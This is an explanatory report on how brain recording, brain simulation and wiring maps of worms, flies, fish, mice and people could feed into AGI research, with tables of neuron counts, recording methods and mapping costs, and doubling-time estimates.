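# Brain scanning and brain simulation as inputs to artificial general intelligence research

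## What brain scans and brain simulations are, and how they could reach AGI research

Brain scanning measures a brain's activity or structure with instruments such as microscopes, electrodes and MRI machines. Brain simulation uses a computer model to reproduce the activity or behaviour of nervous tissue. Neuroscientists do both mainly to understand brains and treat their diseases. Both also interest researchers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, because the human brain is the only undisputed example of a physical system that can do this. Whether better scans and larger simulations could help anyone build AGI, or build it sooner, depends on what a scan captures and what an AI developer could do with it.

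### Neurons, synapses, spikes and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At a typical synapse, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a spike. Synapses differ in strength, so some inputs affect the receiving neuron much more than others.

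In a 1943 paper, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts simplified the neuron to a switch that is either on or off. A network of these model neurons can compute whether statements are true or false. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the first artificial neural network to that paper.

Real nervous systems are more complicated. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which neuroscientists often study, only a few neurons seem to spike; the rest use signals that rise and fall smoothly. The worm's genes also encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between neurons that share no synapse. One group of researchers activated worm neurons with light and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes not predicted from the wiring.

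Brains learn through lasting changes in their neurons and synapses, called plasticity. For AI, the important distinction is between the learning algorithm, which is the rule by which a network changes with experience, and the connection strengths that the rule has produced so far. A map of a brain's wiring at one moment can give some indication of the strengths, but it does not directly show the rule.

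### What a brain model needs

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed slicing a preserved brain and imaging the slices finely enough to see every synapse. Software would turn the images into a model of the cells and their connections, and a computer would run that model with a simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the work to move from worms and insects through mice to humans, and they argued that it would take detailed knowledge of the brain's parts but little understanding of how those parts produce intelligence.

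Their three requirements were scanning, interpretation of the scans, and simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) instead lists recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and software that runs the two together. Recording living brains is now a separate requirement because a wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how each one behaves. A modeller who has only the map must guess many numbers, such as how much input a neuron needs before it fires. Recordings narrow these guesses. They can also be used to test the finished model, which should predict recorded activity that its makers did not use to fit it.

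The software can model neurons simply or in detail. A common simple model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and spikes at a threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the flow of charged particles through its membrane. Synapses can have fixed strengths or change with use. Modellers often connect the network to a simulated body, so that the body's senses drive the network and the network's output moves the limbs. They then compare the simulated behaviour with the real animal's.

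### Scanning a living brain and mapping a dead one

News stories use "brain scan" for two kinds of work that share hardly any equipment. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes scanning living people with a strong magnet, which will not show individual synapses. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) is about Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for a map of the fruit fly's brain. Those images do not record spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons fire.

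Current methods of scanning a living brain capture only part of its activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, which is why so much human research relies on it, but it tracks blood oxygen, which only indirectly reflects the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. Calcium imaging films neurons that glow when active. It covers many cells but is too slow to catch most single spikes. Electrodes catch spikes, but only from nearby cells. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal, not even the worm, in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once with every spike resolved. They expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult because the obstacles are physical.

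Technicians map a dead brain by fixing it with chemicals, cutting it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photographing them with an electron microscope, which uses electrons instead of light and can show single synapses. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section. People then correct the software's errors, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses.

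Fixed tissue keeps for years, so a laboratory can take its time mapping one brain or buy more microscopes and go faster. Extra money can therefore speed up mapping in a way that it can't speed up recording. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per mapped neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold since the first worm map of 1986. But mapping destroys the brain, so researchers who want both activity and wiring from the same animal must record first and slice afterwards, and few have done so. Electron microscopy also misses most of the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Expansion microscopy can keep labels on some of them, which is a large part of its appeal.

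### How large the brains are

| Animal | Neurons | Times the row above | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | – | Complete wiring map |
| Fruit fly, adult female brain | 139,255 | about 460 | Complete wiring map |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 | Estimate |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 | Estimate from four brains |

The top two rows are counts. Sandberg and Bostrom give the worm's usual figure of 302, which some later authors put at 300. The fly figure comes from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), whose connectome also includes 54.5 million synapses. That connectome leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published in September 2026, describes the largest brain map to date, which covers a male fly's brain and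 nerve cord.

The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is much less certain than its fame suggests. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced it to a study of four men's brains, which supports an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count Goriely could find, from five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for judging how far brain mapping has to go, since an error of a third is small compared with the more than thousandfold gap between mouse and human.

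If anything, neuron counts understate that gap, because human neurons have more synapses each. The fly connectome averages about 390 synapses per neuron. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 emulation report, gives figures in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that imply 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron in people.

Neuron counts alone also can't be used to rank animals by intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Intelligence clearly also depends on what the neurons do and how they connect.

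### Simulation and emulation

A brain emulation meets a stricter standard than a simulation, because it reproduces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, at a stated level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, because many different brains could have produced the same pages.

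Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here f is the rule that updates the brain's state from one moment to the next, and g is the rule that turns that state into behaviour. A model with its own state X and its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

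Even a very accurate model of a brain would drift away from the original, because neural networks can be chaotic. In a network of just three neurons, tiny differences at the start can grow until two copies behave quite differently. Instead of an exact match, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

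People in the field use the term "brain simulator" loosely. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, quoted Schons in May 2026 as calling large language models "brain simulators" in a sense, since they replicate some human behaviour. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's, and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers. The difference in wording matters little, because in both places Schons claims that these models do not reach their answers the way a brain does.

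According to Schons, an emulation must contain a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with activity. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

### Four routes from brain research to AGI

The most literal route is to emulate a human brain and use the emulation as the AGI. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success is an emulation that can do all the tasks of some normally human job, which comes close to AGI by definition. Eon Systems is the company pursuing this most openly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual fly body, plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually wants to emulate a human brain. Its co-founder, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain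 to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, calls emulation the "counterpart to artificial intelligence". Eon has published code for the brain model, which builds on earlier academic work, but had not released the new part, the link to the body. Eon also uses the word "emulation" loosely, since the Allen Institute's May 2026 article puts full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years away.

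A model built from one animal's scans would show that this route can work if it did what that animal would do in situations nobody had used to tune it. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a test in which researchers train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation remembers the training. A more basic uncertainty is whether there is some scale, perhaps that of the synapse, below which a modeller can replace all the detail with a simple summary. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such scale. Evidence on costs also matters, but only once small emulations work.

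A developer could instead copy only one part of the brain's workings, such as a circuit, a learning algorithm, or the reward signals that steer an animal's learning by marking outcomes as good or bad. Flourish, a startup led by Thomas Reardon, is trying this approach. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes its aim as energy-efficient AI. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, a Ukrainian report that draws on Wired, adds that Flourish is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small repeating units of the brain's outer layer, and hopes to apply the principles it finds to silicon chips.

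Copying a principle from the brain takes far less data than copying a whole brain, but it requires the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers have to work out which features of a circuit matter to its function and which exist only because brains are made of living cells. A direct test of whether a borrowed feature helps is to compare two AI systems with the same training data and computing budget, one with the feature and one without. The history of AI is also relevant. If past advances came largely from neuroscience, more neuroscience should help, but if engineers mostly found the same ideas on their own, a new brain map may come too late to be useful to them.

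Brain recordings could also serve as training data. Researchers could train an AI system to match recorded brain activity while it learns its ordinary task, in the hope that it picks up some of the brain's way of representing the world. Stanford's project is close to this. The Transmitter reports a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and to train a large AI model on it. The stated goal is a digital twin of the human brain for science, not a general AI. Training on brain recordings requires neither a connectome nor much theory. Its weakness is the same as in the diary example, because a recording holds much more than a diary but still only a small part of what goes on in the brain.

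Predicting brain activity well does not in itself make a model more capable. Training on brain recordings would need to improve an AI system's performance on other tasks, and improve it more than the same amount of extra training on ordinary text or images would. Scrambled recordings make a good control, because if they help as much as real ones, the benefit did not come from the brain.

The last route helps forecast AGI rather than build it. If someone can estimate how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would match a human brain, forecasters can predict when computers that powerful will become affordable and treat that date as a clue to when AGI might arrive. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites estimates from 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. The ends of that range differ by a factor of a thousand, which is about ten doublings. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles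 every two years, the resulting dates are about twenty years apart.

Better brain data could narrow the range by showing how much detail a working model of nervous tissue needs. It could not establish that AI needs as much computing as a brain, since an artificial system may use its operations more or less efficiently than neurons do. Researchers can check this by measuring how much computing AI systems use when they match people on a given task.

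## Trends in recording living brains

Emulating a brain, or training an AI system on brain activity, first requires recording that activity. Neuroscientists can now record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, up from a few thousand in 2008. But no instrument can yet record that many neurons fast enough to detect single spikes.

### How the instruments work

Electrodes pick up the small voltage changes that a spike causes in the fluid around a neuron. The best-known modern example is the Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle 70 by 20 micrometres across with hundreds or thousands of metal contacts along its length. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) explains that each contact picks up several nearby neurons, and each neuron's spike appears on several neighbouring contacts, larger on the near ones and smaller on the far ones. Software uses those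 differences to work out which spikes came from the same cell, a step called spike sorting. Neuroscientists do not agree on the best way to do it. Spike sorting also favours cells with large or frequent spikes, as *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) notes, and it misses neurons that stay silent throughout an experiment.

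Calcium imaging relies on the calcium that rushes into a neuron when it fires. Researchers give the animal a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, usually a version of GCaMP, and film the glow through a microscope. Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can film their brains without surgery. In a mouse, a surgeon first has to put a window in the skull.

The glow lags behind the spikes. With GCaMP7f, it takes about 60 milliseconds to rise halfway and 150 to fall halfway, so spikes in quick succession blur together. A newer version rises halfway in 2 to 7 milliseconds, but the microscope then limits the speed of recording. It typically takes 30 images a second of a single plane, and only 1 to 5 a second when it scans several planes to cover a volume.

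Voltage imaging uses proteins or dyes that sit in the neuron's membrane and respond to the voltage itself, which makes single spikes visible. The signal is faint because the membrane holds much less of the protein than the inside of a cell could, and because the protein's brightness changes by only 2 to 50% for a swing of 100 millivolts, while a calcium indicator's can change by more than 1,000%. To collect enough light hundreds of times a second, researchers have to illuminate the tissue strongly, which damages it and typically limits a session to minutes instead of hours.

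fMRI can follow activity through blood oxygen because active neurons use oxygen up and the body sends fresh blood to replace it. The scanner, which works with a strong magnet and radio waves, divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and produces one number for each voxel every one to three seconds.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the figures in this table, which are current to September 2025.

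| Method | Coverage | Speed | Invasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode probes | Hundreds to a few thousand neurons close to the probes | At least 10,000 samples per second; catches single spikes | Surgery, with probes pushed into the brain |
| Calcium imaging | About a million neurons in mouse cortex; about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain | Usually 1 to 30 images per second; misses many single spikes | Genetic modification; in mice, also a window in the skull |
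| Voltage imaging | 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish; about 300 in mouse cortex | 200 to 400 images per second; catches single spikes | Usually as for calcium imaging, with more damage from light |
| fMRI | Whole human brain, in voxels that usually hold hundreds of thousands of neurons | One image every 1 to 3 seconds, of a blood response that lasts about 10 seconds | None |

### Growth in neuron counts

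Electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom published their emulation roadmap, and several thousand by 2025. Over the same period, calcium imaging went from recording a few thousand neurons to about a million in mouse cortex, and voltage imaging went from hundreds to tens of thousands.

The best-known estimate of the long-run trend comes from Stevenson and Kording's *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011). They examined 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had grown roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. They compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Fifteen years later, Musacchio judged that the prediction had largely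 held, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

Later estimates mostly give faster growth. Urai and colleagues added a decade of new recordings and found the 7.4-year trend "borne out" for electrodes, with calcium imaging growing faster. But *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, refit their electrode data and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. The estimates differ largely because a straight line fitted to logarithms gives every decade equal weight, while the blog's model gives more weight to large numbers and so to recent years. A second model, which let growth speed up, put the current doubling time at 3.6 years, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. That interval is narrow only because it assumes the model has the right shape. When Stevenson redid the analysis with slightly different models, the results ranged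 from 4.5 to 5.6 years. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a web page that collects new electrode records, still gives the old figure of about 7 years.

A rough calculation supports the shorter estimates for recent years. If electrodes recorded 300 neurons in 2008 and between 3,000 and 5,000 in 2025, the count doubled three or four times in 17 years, or once every four to five years. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate a doubling time of roughly five years.

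For imaging, xcorr estimated a doubling time of a little under two years and cautioned that new data could change the estimate a great deal. The doubling time may well have lengthened since. The Kavli Foundation's *One Million Brain Cells and Counting* reported that Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University had passed a million neurons with a fast technique called light beads microscopy. Urai and colleagues listed a recording of a million neurons in a draft from March 2021, and a million was still the most that Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025, although the record would have quadrupled by then at the earlier pace.

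Forecasts of when anyone will record a whole mouse brain are therefore very uncertain. Urai and colleagues extrapolated that it was between two decades and a century away. Simple calculations give a similar range. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so imaging, starting from a million, would need about six more doublings. These would take 12 years if each took two years, and 45 years if each took 7.4. Electrodes, starting from 3,000 neurons, would need more than 14 doublings, which would take over a century at the original pace of 7.4 years each.

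### Counting speed as well as neurons

These counts treat very different measurements as equal. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review, points out that "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things as methods multiplied. An electrode can time a neuron's spikes to the millisecond, but calcium imaging may take only one or two blurred readings of each neuron per second.

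Zanichelli and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call the instantaneous information rate. For N neurons sampled f times a second,

rate = N × min(f, 200).

They cap the sampling rate at 200 per second to make the methods easier to compare, since electrodes take ten or more samples of each spike, which would otherwise inflate their totals. The resulting measure is neuron readings per second.

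Manley and colleagues (2024) used light beads microscopy to image a million mouse neurons twice per second, which gives 2 million readings per second. The Allen Institute's Visual Behavior Neuropixels project used electrodes to record more than 200,000 neurons from 81 mice, or about 2,500 per mouse. The institute gathered these totals over many experiments, so 2,500 is a generous estimate of how many neurons it recorded at once. That estimate gives at most about 500,000 readings per second, or 200 per neuron. The imaging study covered at least 400 times as many neurons but collected only about four times as many readings per second.

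Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at the capped rate of 200 readings per second each would give 14 billion readings per second. The table compares these recordings with that maximum, and two zebrafish recordings with the maximum for a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second, capped | Readings per second | Share of that animal's ceiling |
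|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, calcium imaging | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2 million | 0.014% |
| Mouse, electrodes | up to about 2,500 | 200 | up to 0.5 million | up to 0.004% |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 | 0.4% |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | 25,000 to 33,000 | 200 | 5 to 6.6 million | 25 to 33% |

The mouse imaging figure could be somewhat higher, because Zanichelli and colleagues elsewhere give a rate of 6 to 10 images per second for million-neuron recordings. Even at 10 images per second, the figure would be only 0.07% of the ceiling.

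The two measures differ more in the zebrafish rows. Calcium imaging captures nearly all the neurons in the larval zebrafish brain, but its coverage by this measure is still very low. Voltage imaging scores far higher despite covering fewer than half as many neurons. The voltage result comes from a single fish with its head held still, so it is too early to treat it as routine. If other laboratories can repeat it over longer sessions, voltage imaging will probably matter more to emulation than filming more neurons slowly.

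Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the information rate of the best recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. Their measure does not account for noise or the length of the recording. It also counts every reading as equally informative. Energy models of the rodent cortex use an average firing rate of only about four spikes a second per neuron, so at 200 readings a second, most readings would contain no spike.

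### How much of each brain researchers have covered

The larval zebrafish comes closest to full coverage. Misha Ahrens and colleagues recorded about 80% of its neurons in 2013, and later calcium recordings have stayed at roughly that level. Recordings of the worm cover about half of its neurons, though it has only about 300. One of the larger worm datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, filmed in about 60 freely moving animals for 16 minutes each. The worm's body bends and stretches as it crawls, which makes it hard to track which glowing dot is which neuron. In the adult fruit fly, air-filled breathing tubes and fat deposits block the view.

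By September 2025, no one had passed 90% in any animal, even at the slow speeds of calcium imaging. Older papers can give a different impression because many neuroscientists use "whole-brain" loosely. For example, Urai and colleagues list the worm and the larval zebrafish among the animals with whole-brain recordings.

A million neurons is about a tenth of a mouse's cortex and a little over 1% of its brain. Recording that many at once requires clamping the mouse's head. A microscope under 3 grams, light enough for a freely moving mouse to carry, records about 1,000 neurons at once. Clamping matters for testing an emulation because a mouse with its head clamped shows little of the behaviour that the emulation should reproduce.

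Some purposes may not require recording every neuron. Urai and colleagues describe several experiments in which a few shared patterns across many neurons accounted for most of the activity relevant to behaviour. If that holds generally, researchers could learn what a circuit computes from a modest sample of its neurons. They suggest testing this in small animals by discarding part of a near-complete recording and checking how much is lost. Stevenson and Kording found, in two sets of recordings, that models of how neurons influence one another improved only logarithmically with the number recorded, so each doubling gave the same small gain.

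A researcher looking for one principle in a brain circuit to use in an AI system could need recordings from far fewer neurons than one trying to emulate the whole animal. An emulation also has to reproduce unusual neurons accurately, including those that were silent during the recording.

Most recordings are also hard for outsiders to get. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Zanichelli and colleagues, Patrick Mineault and colleagues found about 100,000 hours of brain data of all kinds in freely accessible archives. Recordings of single neurons in animals came to about 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for an hour). A single million-neuron experiment lasting three and a half hours would exceed that total, although at very low speed. In just one of the archives, the ten largest datasets held more than 94% of the neuron-hours. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that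 less than 5% of existing data is public, though this is only their impression. Laboratories could therefore ease some of the shortage without new instruments by sharing the data they already have.

### Recording people

In people, researchers can record single neurons only during or after brain surgery, usually in patients who need the operation anyway or have joined an implant trial. A Neuropixels probe in the human cortex has recorded about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Implants can record for longer but, like the probe, they sample only a tiny patch of the brain. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 flexible threads, and early trial participants recently used theirs for an average of 6.5 hours a day.

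Most other whole-brain human data comes from fMRI. Studies typically use voxels a few millimetres wide, and high-resolution ones reach one millimetre. Stronger magnets allow smaller voxels. Hospital scanners usually have a magnetic field of 1.5 or 3 tesla. A custom 7-tesla scanner has imaged activity across the whole brain in voxels 0.56 millimetres wide, and the 11.7-tesla Iseult scanner has gone below half a millimetre.

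A voxel half a millimetre wide has an eighth of the volume of a one-millimetre voxel, so it contains thousands of neurons or, at best, hundreds, instead of tens of thousands. Getting from a thousand neurons to one would require voxels another ten times narrower. The main obstacle, however, is that fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and these spread beyond the neurons that caused them because a small blood vessel supplies many neurons. This spread already limits how sharp the image can be at one millimetre.

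The blood response is also slow, and a stronger magnet does not speed it up. It takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image of a listener's brain. Better scanners can map where activity happens in more detail, but they will not recover the spikes. An AI system trained on fMRI can learn only from this blurred signal.

fMRI is expensive as well. A 7-tesla scanner can cost more than $10 million, and researchers often put the running cost of fMRI at about $1,000 an hour. At that price the 14,000 hours that Stanford plans to collect for its digital twin would cost about $14 million.

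Large brain-scan datasets cover either many people briefly or a few people at length. UK Biobank, a British health study, set out to scan 100,000 people, each for a short time. The Natural Scenes Dataset covers eight people, who each looked at thousands of photographs in a 7-tesla scanner over dozens of sessions. Zanichelli and colleagues report that openly shared fMRI datasets usually contain at most 10 to 20 hours per person, and that the most intensive reach 200. Long recordings of a few people are more useful for training an AI system on one person's brain activity, because brains differ and a short scan of each person provides little to learn from. They are also expensive, since 200 hours of scanner time for one person costs about $200,000.

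### Physical limits in large brains

The obstacles to recording a whole mouse brain differ by method. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) compares the main methods by the resolution they can reach, the heat they produce and the amount of tissue they push aside.

The worst problem for electrodes is space. Suppose one Neuropixels needle could pick up 500 neurons along 5 millimetres of its length. Covering the 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would take 140,000 needles. Each would displace 0.007 cubic millimetres of tissue, for a total of about 980 cubic millimetres, roughly twice the volume of the brain. Thinner needles would help, but each one also needs wiring to carry its signals out. Even today's probes have more contacts than they can read at once. One model has 960 and reads 384 at a time.

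Light does not displace tissue, but scattering limits how deep a microscope can focus. An ordinary fluorescence microscope can focus only 200 to 300 micrometres down. Two-photon microscopes reach 600 to 800 micrometres by using infrared light, which scatters less, and by making the fluorescent protein glow only at the focus, where two photons arrive almost together. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, which is deep enough to see below a mouse's cortex, but a human brain is about 93 millimetres high.

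These microscopes also have to scan the tissue point by point with a laser. The more neurons the laser scans, the less time it spends on each and the noisier each reading becomes, unless researchers take fewer images per second. A stronger laser would reduce the noise, but it heats and damages the brain. This is why the million-neuron recording is so slow, and why a better camera alone would not speed it up.

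MRI measures signals from water molecules. These molecules drift during measurement, which blurs fine detail, and they need time to settle after each radio pulse, which limits speed. A new chemical sensor could in principle free MRI from its dependence on blood, but it would not remove either limit.

Researchers disagree about how firm these limits are. Zanichelli and colleagues think a recording of every neuron in a human brain is "permanently out of reach", though they set 100 million neurons as a challenge for the coming decade. xcorr was more hopeful in 2021, saying that light-based methods could "perhaps" record every human brain cell within 25 years if progress continued at the same pace and someone solved the scattering problem. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* suggests placing tiny light detectors inside the brain, close enough to the neurons that scattering hardly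 matters.

Ultrasound is another possibility, since it travels much further through soft tissue than light does. Higher frequencies could in theory resolve single neurons. But so far, ultrasound images of the brain resolve only about a tenth of a millimetre and mostly track blood flow, as fMRI does. The first genetically encoded ultrasound sensor for calcium takes 3.5 seconds to reach half its full signal.

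None of these ideas has come close to covering a mammal's brain, and the million-neuron record stood for more than four years, so the pessimists have the better case for now. If they are right, anyone who wants to emulate a mammal will have to infer how most of its neurons behave without recording them. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its activity in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply that relation to wiring maps of larger brains. Nobody has yet shown that the relation carries over from a fish to a mouse, as the plan requires.

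## Trends in mapping the brain's wiring

Inferring a mouse's brain activity from its wiring requires a map of the wiring, and no complete map exists. The largest brain that researchers have completely mapped and checked is the fruit fly's. In mice and people, they have imaged pieces of about a cubic millimetre and checked only a small part of each. The cost of mapping a neuron has roughly halved every five years since the 1980s, which is far too slow for the mouse map that some advocates of brain emulation now propose.

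### From tissue to map

Mapping the brain's wiring requires seeing very small structures. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across, with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres between its two sides. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Electron microscopes resolve much finer detail, and mappers usually aim for voxels 10 to 20 nanometres wide.

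Technicians pump fixative through the animal's blood vessels as it dies, to preserve the tissue's structure. They then remove the brain and stain it with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes stand out under an electron beam. Chemicals soak into tissue slowly, so a larger brain must be processed in slabs about a millimetre thick. Larger brains are harder to cut cleanly, and every cut severs axons that someone must later match up.

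*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to slice the stained tissue. A laboratory can cut the whole block into sections first, collect them in order on a flexible tape and then photograph them. Or it can photograph the top of the block inside the microscope, shave off a thin layer and repeat. A diamond knife takes off 25 to 100 nanometres at a time, and an ion beam takes off 5 to 20. Sections on tape can be photographed again later, but shaving destroys each layer.

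The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They can collect 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the long-run rate at 100 to 200 million after accounting for sample changes and downtime. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million.

Once the images are ready, software processes them. In the newest fly project, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, a generative AI model first filled the small gaps between neighbouring blocks of tissue. A second model then traced each neuron through the space inside its membrane.

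Tracing has to be extremely accurate. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick. Software that made one mistake per 10,000 sections would trace the whole axon correctly less than 1% of the time. Mistakes can break one neuron into pieces or join two neurons into one.

Most of the money goes on proofreading. Early teams that traced neurons entirely by hand needed about 11 hours per neuron. Software has cut that time for simple cells, but one expert told Zanichelli and colleagues that correcting just the local part of one axon from a pyramidal neuron, a large and common cell type in the mouse cortex, still takes about 40 hours. At $10 an hour, that is $400. The corrections also help train the next version of the software, so each proofread map makes the next one somewhat cheaper.

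### The maps so far

| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | about 5,000 | All, traced by hand |
| Fly, female brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | All |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2024 | about 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons (0.7%) |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | Axons of about 1,700 neurons (1.4%) |
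| Fly, female brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | about 160,000 | – | Published as complete |
| Fly, male brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,700 | over 300 million | All |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | Unfinished | about 100,000 | – | Under way |

Zanichelli and colleagues give the figures for the worm, mouse and human tissue. The worm map combines data from several animals. Its makers had hoped to use a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, but gave up after about two years and traced the cells on photographic prints with coloured pens. The biologist Gerry Rubin, who was a student in the same laboratory, told reporters that story when the male fly map came out.

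A team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of the female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *Nature* (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) released the male map as a preprint almost a year before its formal publication (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*). The neuron count comes from WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, and Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes both the brain and nerve cord as fully proofread.

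The synapse counts are not comparable between rows. The female fly brain averages about 390 synapses per neuron and the male nervous system about 1,800. Two flies of the same species can't differ that much, so the teams must have counted differently. One likely reason is that a single release site in a fly often faces several receiving neurons, and a team can count that as one synapse or several.

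Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, a Brazilian magazine report, gives the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex more than 200,000 neurons, but that total probably includes other kinds of cell. The project, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), took seven years and more than 150 scientists. The team filmed the neurons' activity before slicing the tissue. For borrowing a circuit principle for AI, this small, partly checked map may be more useful than a complete fly wiring map, because it covers mammalian cortex and combines wiring and activity from the same cells.

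Mapping of the larval zebrafish brain has progressed slowly. By 2025, several teams had imaged a whole larval brain, with software tracing complete and proofreading under way. In September 2026, *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* still listed the larval zebrafish as a map in progress.

More maps of the same species would also help, because one map can't show which connections are typical and which are unique to that animal. A comparison of the male fly with a female found 289 neurons only in the male and 71 only in the female, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. The male map took about four years, so a large sample will have to wait until mapping gets faster.

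### The cost of mapping a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including preparation, scanning, tracing and proofreading. For recent zebrafish projects they estimate about $100. That is a 165-fold fall over the 39 years from 1986 to 2025, so

halving time = 39 / log₂(16,500 / 100) ≈ 5.3 years.

Jain and Lichtman note that the first worm map took a decade and that a later team finished eight in two years, which is 40 times as fast. As a rough check, if that speed-up took the 35 years from 1986 to 2021, the pace doubled every six or seven years.

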